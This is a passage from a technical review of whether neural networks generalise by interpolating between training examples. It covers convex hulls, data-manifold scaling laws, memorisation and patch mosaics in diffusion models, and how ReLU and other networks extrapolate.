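gave sharp spikes at the training points and close to the best possible test error. The tiny ripples in many units add up at a training point and cancel elsewhere. When they removed the ripples after training, the smooth part that remained was close to the true function. So networks can combine a simple function with spikes, but ordinary ReLU networks didn't do so here without help.

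Proofs of benign overfitting often assume that the number of input variables grows with the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues object that in real tasks the number of input variables stays fixed as the data grows. Haas and colleagues add that benign overfitting is easier to achieve in classification than in regression, because a classifier can be right even if its score is distorted. But the image networks trained with flipped labels were classifiers, and they still made the extra errors.

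### Smoothness without accuracy

Large networks may spread wrong labels over wide areas, yet their test error falls as they grow past the interpolation threshold. Gamba and colleagues argue that this happens because the areas around correct labels also widen and become more regular, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones. To test this, they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and left the other classes intact. Larger networks became smoother around both correctly and wrongly labeled training images. Test error showed double descent for the intact classes but not for the corrupted ones.

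They also trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with every label corrupted. Sharpness again peaked near the threshold and fell in larger networks, while accuracy on new images stayed close to chance. Extra weights therefore made the fit smoother around the training points even when the labels had no pattern to learn. This strongly supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that smoothness alone does not explain accuracy. They suggest that the way people collect and organise data may partly explain why smooth functions often predict well.

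Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the usual guarantees, which limit the gap between training and test error, cannot explain why networks succeed when some labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, even the best exact fit has zero error on the training data and 10% on new data from the same source, however much training data there is.

A single label should decide the answer over a wide area when the label is correct but the example is rare. If a training set contains one photograph of a hairless cat, a network that doesn't fit its label will probably misclassify other hairless cats. Feldman and Zhang studied such cases in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They call an example memorised if networks trained with it are much more likely to give its label than networks trained without it. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets of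 standard image data sets.

Many of the memorised examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were correctly labelled and unusual. Removing the memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected the prediction for one test image, and the two images were often very similar. In these rare cases, the prediction depends on a close neighbour, as smooth interpolation requires, though Feldman and Zhang selected the pairs by influence and only then compared the images.

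## Do new inputs lie between the training points?

A method can interpolate only if new inputs fall between its training examples. After a thousand random training points on a line, the next one lands between the smallest and the largest 99.8% of the time. For images, whether new inputs fall between the training examples depends on how "between" is defined.

### The convex hull in many dimensions

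Balestriero and colleagues say a new input lies between the training points if it falls inside the convex hull of those points. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d, and inside if N is above it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

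Even this is far too low for a typical new point. In 100 dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies more than 0.993 of the radius from the centre. A slice through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a small cap of the ball. If no training point lies in the cap, the hull cannot contain the new point. The cap fits inside a ball of radius 0.12, which has less than 10⁻⁹² of the volume, so almost certainly none of 10¹³ training points would fall in it. The theorem's threshold appears to mark a different event, when any one of the points first falls inside the hull of the others. Correcting this strengthens the paper's conclusion.

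Data on a thin surface can have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues tested the extreme case, a one-dimensional curve that runs between the corners of a simplex (a triangle's counterpart in many dimensions). The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. On a circle, no point lies in the hull of other points, however many there are. But with 100 evenly spaced training points, a new point on the circle is never more than 0.0005 of the radius outside the hull, so a point can count as extrapolation and still lie extremely close to the data.

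For real images, they cropped each picture to a central patch or shrank it, then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values and was negligible long before they reached the full image. They then used ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random.

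| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point outside the hull on 30 coordinates is also outside on all 512, so the share of images inside the hull cannot be higher in the full representation. Since networks classify images outside the hull well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor predictor of accuracy. Their conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether networks depend on nearby examples.

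### Moving along the data manifold

Chollet uses "interpolation" differently, to mean moving between points along the data manifold. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's outline of a chapter in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, illustrates this with handwritten digits. Every point on the manifold is a valid digit, whereas averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't produce one. The chapter relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on a smooth, connected surface. On this account, a network learns an approximation of the surface and interpolates along it, so it needs training examples that cover the surface densely. The circle fits this definition well because a new point lies between its two neighbours along the curve, even though it is outside the hull.

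Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface inside trained networks. He trained fully connected and convolutional networks, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then froze them. He trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, on the activity of those units. He then fed the reconstructions back into the frozen network to see how narrow the autoencoder's layer could be before accuracy dropped. Four to eight dimensions were enough, and more accurate networks needed fewer. In spaces that small, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

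This reverses the hull result, partly because reducing the number of dimensions itself tends to put more points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues illustrated the problem with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but eight popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions all lost this information.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted a correct answer better than hull membership did. With 16 dimensions, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two. Images far from the training data were more often misclassified even inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, were an exception under some distance measures. He takes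 the overall result as support for Chollet's "local generalization".

Local interpolation predicts this finding, but a classifier that did not use nearby training examples could produce it too. Suppose the training examples form two tight clusters in the last layer, one per class, separated by a straight boundary. Ambiguous images would land in the empty region between the clusters, where they would be both far from every training example and likely to be misclassified.

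### How fast should the error fall?

The manifold hypothesis also makes a numerical prediction. Divide a d-dimensional surface into N equal pieces. The width of each piece, s, is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat facet over each piece and the true function is smooth, the error is proportional to s². The linear spline through points on y = x², for example, is wrong by h²/4 in the middle of a gap of width h, so halving the gap quarters the error. In d dimensions, therefore,

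error ∝ N^(−2/d),

and halving the error takes 2^(d/2) times as many pieces, or as many examples if they set the limit. That is twice as many at d = 2 and 1,024 times as many at d = 20. If CIFAR images varied freely in all their 3,072 numbers, it would be about 10⁴⁶² times as many. Networks that improve at a practical rate must be exploiting some structure in the data, and a low-dimensional surface is one candidate.

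The predicted error of order N^(−2/d) requires the network's slopes to be about right, as well as an exact fit. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) prove that an exact fit with bounded slopes guarantees an error of order N^(−1/d), because the distance to the nearest example shrinks at that rate. Rohin Shah withdrew part of his plain-language derivation in the Alignment Newsletter after a commenter pointed out that an exact fit does not ensure that the slopes are about right.

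Researchers usually measure the squared error or a classification loss that behaves like it. Squaring the error doubles the exponent, so the loss should follow N^(−α) with α = 4/d. Scaling laws are measured relationships of this form between loss and the size of a network or its training set.

### Do the exponents agree?

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tested the prediction for network size, where N is the number of weights. They point out that the theory would be "tautological" for real data unless one could measure d separately. They estimate d by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. On a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of points, which is a quarter at d = 2 and about one in a thousand at d = 10. The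 method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

In the cleanest experiment, "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also fit the theory well, but the trends on three other image data sets were less clear. For GPT-type language models, α was about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension was at least 90. At 90 dimensions the theory predicts an exponent of 0.044, so the language models improved considerably faster with size than predicted.

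Bahri and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data. The exponent matched 4/d for networks trained to imitate random teacher networks, but they call the relationship on standard image data sets "less clear". Merging CIFAR-100's classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it. One would expect both results if the geometry of the inputs determines the exponent.

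Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum, because a function with simple structure can be learned faster. They demonstrated this with a teacher that summed three separate functions of three inputs each. The data had nine dimensions, but the exponent matched a dimension of about three. Halving the error therefore took roughly 3 times as many weights, rather than the 23 times as many needed to fill in a nine-dimensional surface. This fits their explanation that the students learned each function separately and added the outputs. The result supports the dimension theory, which anticipated it, but counts against the idea that networks simply fill in the surface on which the data lie.

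The minimum also makes the theory hard to refute, because any faster learning counts as agreement. Yet a network would learn faster if it had found a rule and no longer needed close neighbours.

### Newer tests and a rival for text

Some recent papers assume the theory and infer the dimension d from the exponent α. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers at least 7 dimensions for chemistry models from an exponent of 0.54. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α and gets about 5.7 for language models trained with a well-chosen balance of data and model size. The formula 4/α would give about 11 for the same exponent, and Sharma and Kaplan's older exponent gave 53. These estimates cannot test the theory without a separate measurement of d.

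*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) measures dimension separately, in the hidden layers of language models that send each input through only some of their parts. It also estimates one of its theory's constants in two ways, by increasing model size and by increasing the amount of data. It reports that the two estimates do not match exactly, and attributes this to the two experiments probing different sources of error.

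It is also unclear which dimension to measure. Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of text but more than 90 across passages. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports 20 to 25 for the paths that language models' hidden states follow during reasoning.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how loss falls with more training text, without assuming that the data lie on a manifold. It starts from two measurable properties of the text. The correlation between tokens (words or pieces of words) n places apart weakens as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). With P tokens of training text, random noise in the measured correlations is of order P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance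 of about P^(1/(2β)). More text therefore lets the model use longer contexts, and the loss falls towards its limit as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted exponents were 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the learning curves of small transformers agreed within the estimated errors. The theory has no adjustable constants, but it assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast. Their tests reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens, so the theory may not hold for the largest models.

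*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found scaling laws in transformers that learned to predict random walks on graphs, even when the data's correlations contained no power law. Nothing in that set-up requires a smooth surface, so power-law scaling alone is weak evidence that a network interpolates along one.

### Can a learned space make the claim empty?

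One objection from the first section was that interpolating in a space the network has learned may not limit the network in any definite way. For example, suppose a network's inner layers compute whether an odd number of its 20 binary inputs are 1, and its last layer copies the answer. The learned space then contains just two points. Once the training data covers both, every new input lands exactly on a training example in that space, which looks like perfect interpolation. Yet in the original space, all the nearest neighbours of each input have the opposite label. Calling the last step interpolation explains very little, because the inner layers have already computed the answer.

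Chollet also requires the whole mapping to be smooth, but this doesn't exclude parity. Neighbouring inputs are 1 apart and their labels differ by 1, so a function whose slope never exceeds 1 can fit all of them. The same difficulty arises for text, where researchers have even more freedom to choose which inputs count as near each other.

The second prediction requires both a distance measure and a representation to be fixed in advance. In Courtois and colleagues' two-mark task, for example, interpolation works in a plane that only somebody who knew the rule could have chosen. In a post about manifold mixup, a method that trains networks on blends of hidden representations, Cho notes that if training changes the earlier layers, it also changes the space in which the later layers interpolate. Even when the space is fixed, the path between points has to be specified. *On Linear Interpolation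 in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) shows that a straight line in an image generator's internal space can depart arbitrarily far from the shortest path, where length is measured by how much the output changes along the way.

To test the manifold version of the claim fairly, researchers would freeze a representation learned without the task's labels, so that it could not already contain the answers. They would measure distances in that representation, delete training examples either close to the test inputs or far from them, and retrain the layers above. If both deletions affected accuracy equally, or if the network stayed accurate on inputs far from every training example, the claim would fail for that representation. Researchers could also measure the surface's dimension first and use it to predict the learning curve. If the surface had 20 dimensions and ten times the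 data halved the error, where the formula requires 1,024 times, the network would be doing more than interpolating on that surface.

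## What do image generators produce between their training images?

Researchers can compare an image generator's output directly with its training images, whereas a classifier gives only labels, so they have to probe it to find out what it does between training points. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. These models are a good test of smooth interpolation because the function with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce training images. They produce new images because the networks don't learn that function exactly, and the way the learned function differs from it determines what the new images look like.

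### Removing noise in steps

To train a diffusion model, one takes a training image x_i and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, which gives y = x_i + σz. The network's output D(y) should recover x_i. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the training images, the noise and many noise levels. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and lowers σ gradually while following

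dy/dσ = (y − D(y))/σ,

so that each 1% cut in σ moves the image 1% of the way towards the current estimate D(y). (Some versions also rescale the image or add fresh noise at each step.)

For squared error, the best estimate for a noisy image y is the average of the training images that could have produced it, weighted by how probable each one is. The training images are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian, so the best denoiser is

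D*(y) = Σ w_i(y) x_i, with w_i(y) = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖y − x_j‖²/2σ²).

The weights are a softmax of the squared distances. According to *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023), statisticians have known the formula since at least 1961. The formula also gives the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which points towards more probable images. The score equals (D*(y) − y)/σ², so learning to denoise and learning the score are the same task.

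As σ falls, the weights concentrate on a single image. If the squared distances from y to two training images differ by 2, the closer image's weight is 2.7 times the other's at σ = 1 and about 70 billion times the other's at σ = 0.2. As y moves closer to an image, that image's weight also increases, so the process ends at a training image.

Gaussian noise can carry a training image to any point, so an exact fit here fixes the function's values everywhere, not only at the training images. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik et al., 2025) points out that the training loss therefore has only one minimiser. An inductive bias cannot choose among exact fits, so it has to steer the network away from the only one.

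### Two training points on a line

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works through the smallest example, a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1. The best denoiser is D*(y) = tanh(y/σ²). At σ = 0.2 and y = 0.3, its estimate is within a millionth of 1, and the sample moves to 1 as the noise falls. Samples from every starting point except 0 end at −1 or 1.

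At this noise level, D* jumps almost directly from −1 to 1, with a slope of 25 at zero. Smoothing replaces each estimate with an average over a window. Suppose the window extends 1 − 2σ to each side, or 0.6 at σ = 0.2. Around y = 0.3, it runs from −0.3 to 0.9. The unsmoothed estimate is 1 in three-quarters of the window and −1 in the rest, so the average is 0.5. As σ falls, the sample moves towards 0.5 and the window widens just enough to keep the smoothed estimate there, so the sample ends halfway between 0 and the training point at 1. If the window stayed at 0.6 to each side, the smoothed estimate would keep rising and the sample would still end at 1.

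This error adds little to the training loss, which measures mistakes only where noisy training examples fall. The smoothed and exact estimates differ noticeably only more than 2σ from a training point, towards the middle, and only about 2% of noisy examples land there. Smoothing also reduces the total bending of the estimate from 50 to about 3.3. Chen proves that, at low noise, smoothing of this kind comes within a factor of two of the least bending possible for a given small error in the score. One-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay learned functions very close to the smoothed one.

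However, the effect can be weak. If smoothing begins at σ = 0.2, only the same 2% or so of samples end between the two training points, and the rest still land on −1 or 1. Stronger smoothing, which departs from the exact estimate beyond one σ, would leave about 16% in between, but Chen's guarantee does not cover it.

### Spreading along the data surface

Suppose the training points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane. The second coordinate of the exact score is then −y₂/σ². Because this is linear in y₂, averaging it over a symmetric window leaves it unchanged. The process therefore still removes the noise in the second coordinate, and samples spread only along the line through the training points. Stopping the exact process early would instead give training points with noise in both directions.

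Farghly and colleagues prove this for flat data surfaces of any dimension. The squared distance from y to a training point is the sum of a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is the same for every training point, so it doesn't affect the weights, and smoothing the score spreads samples only along the surface. On curved surfaces the result holds approximately. The kernel density estimate, a classical alternative, blurs the density itself and puts samples off the surface in every direction.

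Chen tested networks on curved surfaces. When the training points were evenly spaced around a circle, the generated points formed a polygon with nearly straight sides between neighbours, much like a linear spline. The networks had no weight decay, so ordinary training was enough to smooth the score. Networks also filled in sphere-like surfaces in spaces of up to 20 dimensions. These results are close to smooth interpolation, though the surfaces are far simpler than any set of photographs. The training points also do not determine which surface the samples fill. Farghly and colleagues smoothed the score for one set of points in several ways and got samples on several different surfaces.

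Scarvelis and colleagues applied smoothing to real images without a neural network. They averaged the exact estimate over several small perturbations of y and proved that, with small enough steps, every sample is an average of a group of training images. On butterfly pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, their samples scored at least as well on standard measures as those from a diffusion network trained for about five hours, but had softer details.

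Butterflies suit the method because the pictures are well aligned. Scarvelis and colleagues expect averages of most natural images to look unnatural, so for faces they first used an autoencoder to convert each image to a shorter list of numbers. They say the quality was still below that of the best diffusion networks. Blending whole images in pixel space therefore cannot explain in general how those networks produce convincing pictures. Newer works build on the closed-form estimate, including *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), which also uses it to generate samples without training a score network.

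### When memorisation begins

If image generators produce new images only because they fit their training data imperfectly, they should eventually stop doing so when trained for longer. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 × 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

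With 4 million weights, the networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to memorise after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. With fewer than about 330 faces, the network begins to memorise before it can produce good images.

Larger training sets delayed memorisation in proportion to their size even when every step used the whole set, so seeing each image less often does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the exact score, which changes abruptly between training images at low noise, as tanh(y/σ²) does near zero. Because of spectral bias, the network first learns the gradual part of the score, which is almost the same for any large sample of faces, and only later the abrupt part, which depends on the particular images.

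Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two stages for a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed. In that model, memorisation stops once there are more training examples than hidden units, because the network can no longer represent the exact score. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) also studies the lazy regime, so this part of the theory is still developing. In their experiments, Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train networks with 1 to 16 million weights. With Adam, the more usual optimiser, they found the two stages only on synthetic data, and the stages appeared after far fewer steps. They also cite studies in which the large generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

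### Different training images, the same new faces

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a generated image depends on particular training images. They trained two U-Nets on separate halves of a set of face photographs, with no images in common, then generated images from both networks starting from the same noise.

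With up to 100 training images each, the two networks reproduced faces from their own training sets. With 1,000, their outputs resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble images in either training set. The experiments also included bedroom photographs and a second architecture.

Replacing every training image left the generated faces almost unchanged. This agreement alone would not refute interpolation, since two linear splines through different dense samples of the same curve also nearly coincide. But each spline prediction has close neighbours in both samples, and these faces had none. Nearby examples therefore cannot determine the output if "nearby" means similarity between whole images.

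Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for common structure in how the networks remove noise. For a given noisy image, a denoiser breaks the image into patterns and multiplies each by a factor, usually between 0 and 1. The ideal factor for a pattern of strength c is c²/(c² + σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise. This keeps 90% of a pattern three times as strong as the noise and 8% of a pattern 0.3 times as strong. The trained networks used rippling patterns that followed the outlines in each image and filled its uniform areas.

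These patterns suit photographs, but they also appeared when the team trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. The preference must therefore come partly from the architecture or the training. Two networks can agree because they share this preference, so their agreement does not prove that they have learned the true distribution of faces.

### Mosaics of training patches

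*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) shows how new images follow from two restrictions on convolutional networks, locality and translation symmetry. Locality means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. Translation symmetry means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

The best denoiser that obeys both locality and translation symmetry has the same softmax form as D*, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches each patch of every training image. The estimate for the pixel is the weighted average of the central pixels of those training patches. Different parts of a picture can therefore move towards different training images. A model with only translation symmetry could produce only shifted copies of training images, while one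 with only locality could combine patches but not move them from their original positions.

As the noise disappears, each pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Suppose the training set contains one black image and one white image, and patches are 3 × 3 pixels. A finished image then has only black and white pixels, and each pixel matches the majority of its patch. Any arrangement of black and white stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition, so two training images yield a huge number of new ones. The convex hull of the training set contains only uniform shades of grey, so none of the striped images lies in it.

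Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's images with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, the share of the variation in pixel values that each theory explains. (The paper's text gives 0.90 instead for the ResNets on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.)

| Network and data | Patch theory | Exact optimum D* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
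| ResNet, FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

This is strong evidence because the theory predicts individual images rather than averages. However, the theory has one fitted quantity, the patch size at each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli chose to match the trained networks. Patches start large and shrink to 3 × 3 pixels, so distant parts of a garment develop independently late in the process. As a result, both the theory and the networks sometimes produce trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault in generated pictures.

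A patch mosaic is local, since each pixel depends on the most similar training patches, but those patches are copied rather than blended, much as in one-nearest-neighbour applied to patches. Patch copying may also explain why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two networks agreed, because two large sets of faces contain many of the same patches even when they share no photographs.

The theory is less complete for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. Images from these networks often looked like the predicted mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it, and Kamb and Ganguli leave attention's role to later research. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on their account but calls it a "potential mechanism". All of these tests used small images, so they do not show what large text-to-image models combine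 when they draw an object that no training image contains.

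## What do networks predict far from their training data?

Smooth interpolation implies that a network loses accuracy away from its training data, but does not determine what the network will predict there. Extrapolation here means predicting on inputs outside the range of the training inputs, such as larger numbers, distorted images, new combinations of familiar values or longer sequences.

### Straight lines and constants

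Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction v, the output of a ReLU network changes linearly with distance, with a slope that depends on the direction. At distance t the input is tv, so a unit in the first hidden layer with weights a and bias b receives t(a·v) + b, which changes sign at most once as t grows. If a·v = 0.5 and b = −3, the unit switches on at t = 6 and stays on. After the last switch in the first layer, every unit in the second layer also receives a linear function of t, so it can switch at most once more. The same argument applies to each later layer.

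*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks of any depth and width, and also proves that tanh networks level off to a constant in every direction.

The last switch could still be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, the slope at distance t differs from its final value by an error that shrinks like 1/t. This may be because the fraction of units that have yet to switch shrinks at the same rate. If a·v and b start as Gaussian numbers with the same spread, that fraction is about 1/(πt), which is 3% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100.

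Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers of weights, in over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training data, for ten times the data's range, and fitted a straight line to the network's outputs along each direction. The line explained over 99% of the variation in more than 96% of cases.

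The networks therefore failed outside the training range on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. The splines also failed there on y = x². With suitable settings, the networks succeeded on |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which has kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin.

Networks did best on linear functions, even well beyond the training range, provided the training data covered every direction. If a network has no constants b_i, its output starts at zero everywhere, and all its examples are positive numbers that follow y = 3x, the units that respond to negative inputs stay off throughout training. The network learns 3x for positive inputs and keeps predicting 0 for negative ones. Xu and colleagues proved that in the kernel regime, 2d examples are enough to learn a linear function of d inputs exactly, if they lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites.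 Errors were much larger when the team held one input constant in the training data or allowed some inputs to take only positive values.

*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post, makes the more sweeping claim that no amount of data or computing power will let today's networks work outside the region their training data cover. One commenter objected that networks can approximate any function, and another replied that the approximation theorems apply only to a bounded region. Linear functions are a counterexample to the post's claim, because networks can learn to extrapolate them, but an ordinary ReLU network does fail on most nonlinear functions outside the training range.

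### Building in the right shape

Changing the activation function changes what a network predicts beyond its data. Xu and colleagues found that networks whose units square their inputs could extrapolate quadratic functions, but only with one hidden layer. Three such layers produce polynomials of degree up to 8.

Periodic functions need an activation that repeats. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on sin(x) between −5 and 5, leaving out the stretch from −1 to 1. Outside the range, the ReLU networks continued in straight lines and the tanh networks levelled off. They then replaced the activation with

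x + sin²(ax)/a,

which keeps rising but has a ripple whose frequency depends on a. A network with this activation continued the wave at the right frequency, with a slightly wrong height. It also continued the seasons in temperature records from a Japanese island, where ReLU and tanh networks made no meaningful forecast.

Another test used only 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days. The ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C at 20 days beyond the data. The new network's predictions stayed within the normal range and placed the daily minimum at about 4 am, an hour with no measurements. There was no test set, so the team could only compare the predictions with what doctors know about daily rhythms.

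A bias toward cycles can also produce wrong forecasts. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network on US share prices up to January 2020. Its longer-term forecast was a recession lasting until early 2022, but share prices began setting new records in August 2020.

Xu and colleagues explain the success of graph networks in a similar way. These networks work on nodes joined by edges. In each round, a small ordinary network processes every pair of neighbouring nodes, and each node combines the results, usually by adding them. Suppose the task is to find the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats the update

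d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where d_k(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of an edge. If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, joined to it by edges of length 4 and 1, its new distance is min(7, 6) = 6.

If a graph network combines its results by taking their minimum, its small networks only have to learn addition. Addition is linear, so they can extrapolate it correctly to longer edges. A graph network that sums its results has to approximate the minimum with nonlinear functions, which usually go wrong outside the training range.

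The experiments supported this account for shortest paths and for a second task, finding the largest number of edges at any node, where the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs had 50 to 100. Networks with the right operation built in extrapolated much better on both tasks. The choice of operation mattered less within the training range, so ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to which network will extrapolate. The training graphs also had to vary. Every node in a cycle has two edges, so the answer is always 2, and networks trained only on cycles did worse on general graphs.

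The nonlinear step can be built into the inputs instead. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues calculated the gravitational term for each pair of bodies and gave it to the network. This added no information, but the function left to learn was nearly linear, and predictions for new masses and distances improved. In all these cases, someone who knew part of the solution supplied it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinearity often takes expert knowledge or a long search.

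### Falling back on a constant guess

A blurred or rotated photograph can be unlike the training data without having larger pixel values. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as such inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards the best constant guess, which is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, and for squared error it is the average label.

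The researchers tested eight data sets, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces and Amazon reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant guess. The reviews are weaker evidence because the researchers kept only those the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes.

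Each layer computes Wφ + b, where φ is the list of features from the layer before, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images mostly lie along them. The features of unfamiliar images align less with these directions, so Wφ shrinks from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced almost exactly the best constant guess.

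For example, suppose 80% of the training images are cats and the rest are dogs, and the biases favour "cat" by ln 4, or about 1.39. A familiar dog shifts the difference between the scores by 6 towards "dog", giving "dog" a probability of 99%. If unfamiliar lighting shrinks this shift to 0.6, the probability falls to 31%, and with no shift it is 20%.

The pattern has exceptions. On adversarial examples made from MNIST digits, the features were larger than usual and the predictions moved further from the constant guess. A network that estimated age from faces followed the pattern on blurred pictures, but gave higher estimates on pictures with specks of noise. Kang and colleagues suggest it may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

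ReLU networks can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar images and still follow straight lines along rays. Moving along a ray changes only an input's length, whereas rotating a photograph mostly changes the direction of its list of pixel values. Pixels also have a maximum brightness, and Kang and colleagues' theory limits the length of the inputs. Without biases, a ReLU network satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for any positive t. An unfamiliar image that contributes only 0.2 to a score would contribute 20 if its pixel values were 100 times as large, and biases of ordinary size would then hardly matter. A network can therefore give a cautious answer to a strange image and a very confident one to the same image scaled up.

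This drift towards the best constant guess can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant guess for the reward of naming any particular class is its average, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that makes this guess does better to abstain. The networks abstained more often as the images became noisier, although they had not been trained on noisy images.

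The constant guess fits the prediction that accuracy falls with distance from the training data. But it depends on all the training labels, not just those of the closest examples, so it isn't local.

### The lowest-degree function

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on lists of 1s and −1s, leaving out certain combinations of entries. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries, and the function's degree is the number of entries in the longest product it uses. Of the functions that fit the training data exactly, the networks usually learned one close to the function with the lowest degree.

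Suppose the correct rule is x₁x₂ and every training input has x₁ = 1. The function x₂ then fits all the training data and has degree 1 instead of 2.

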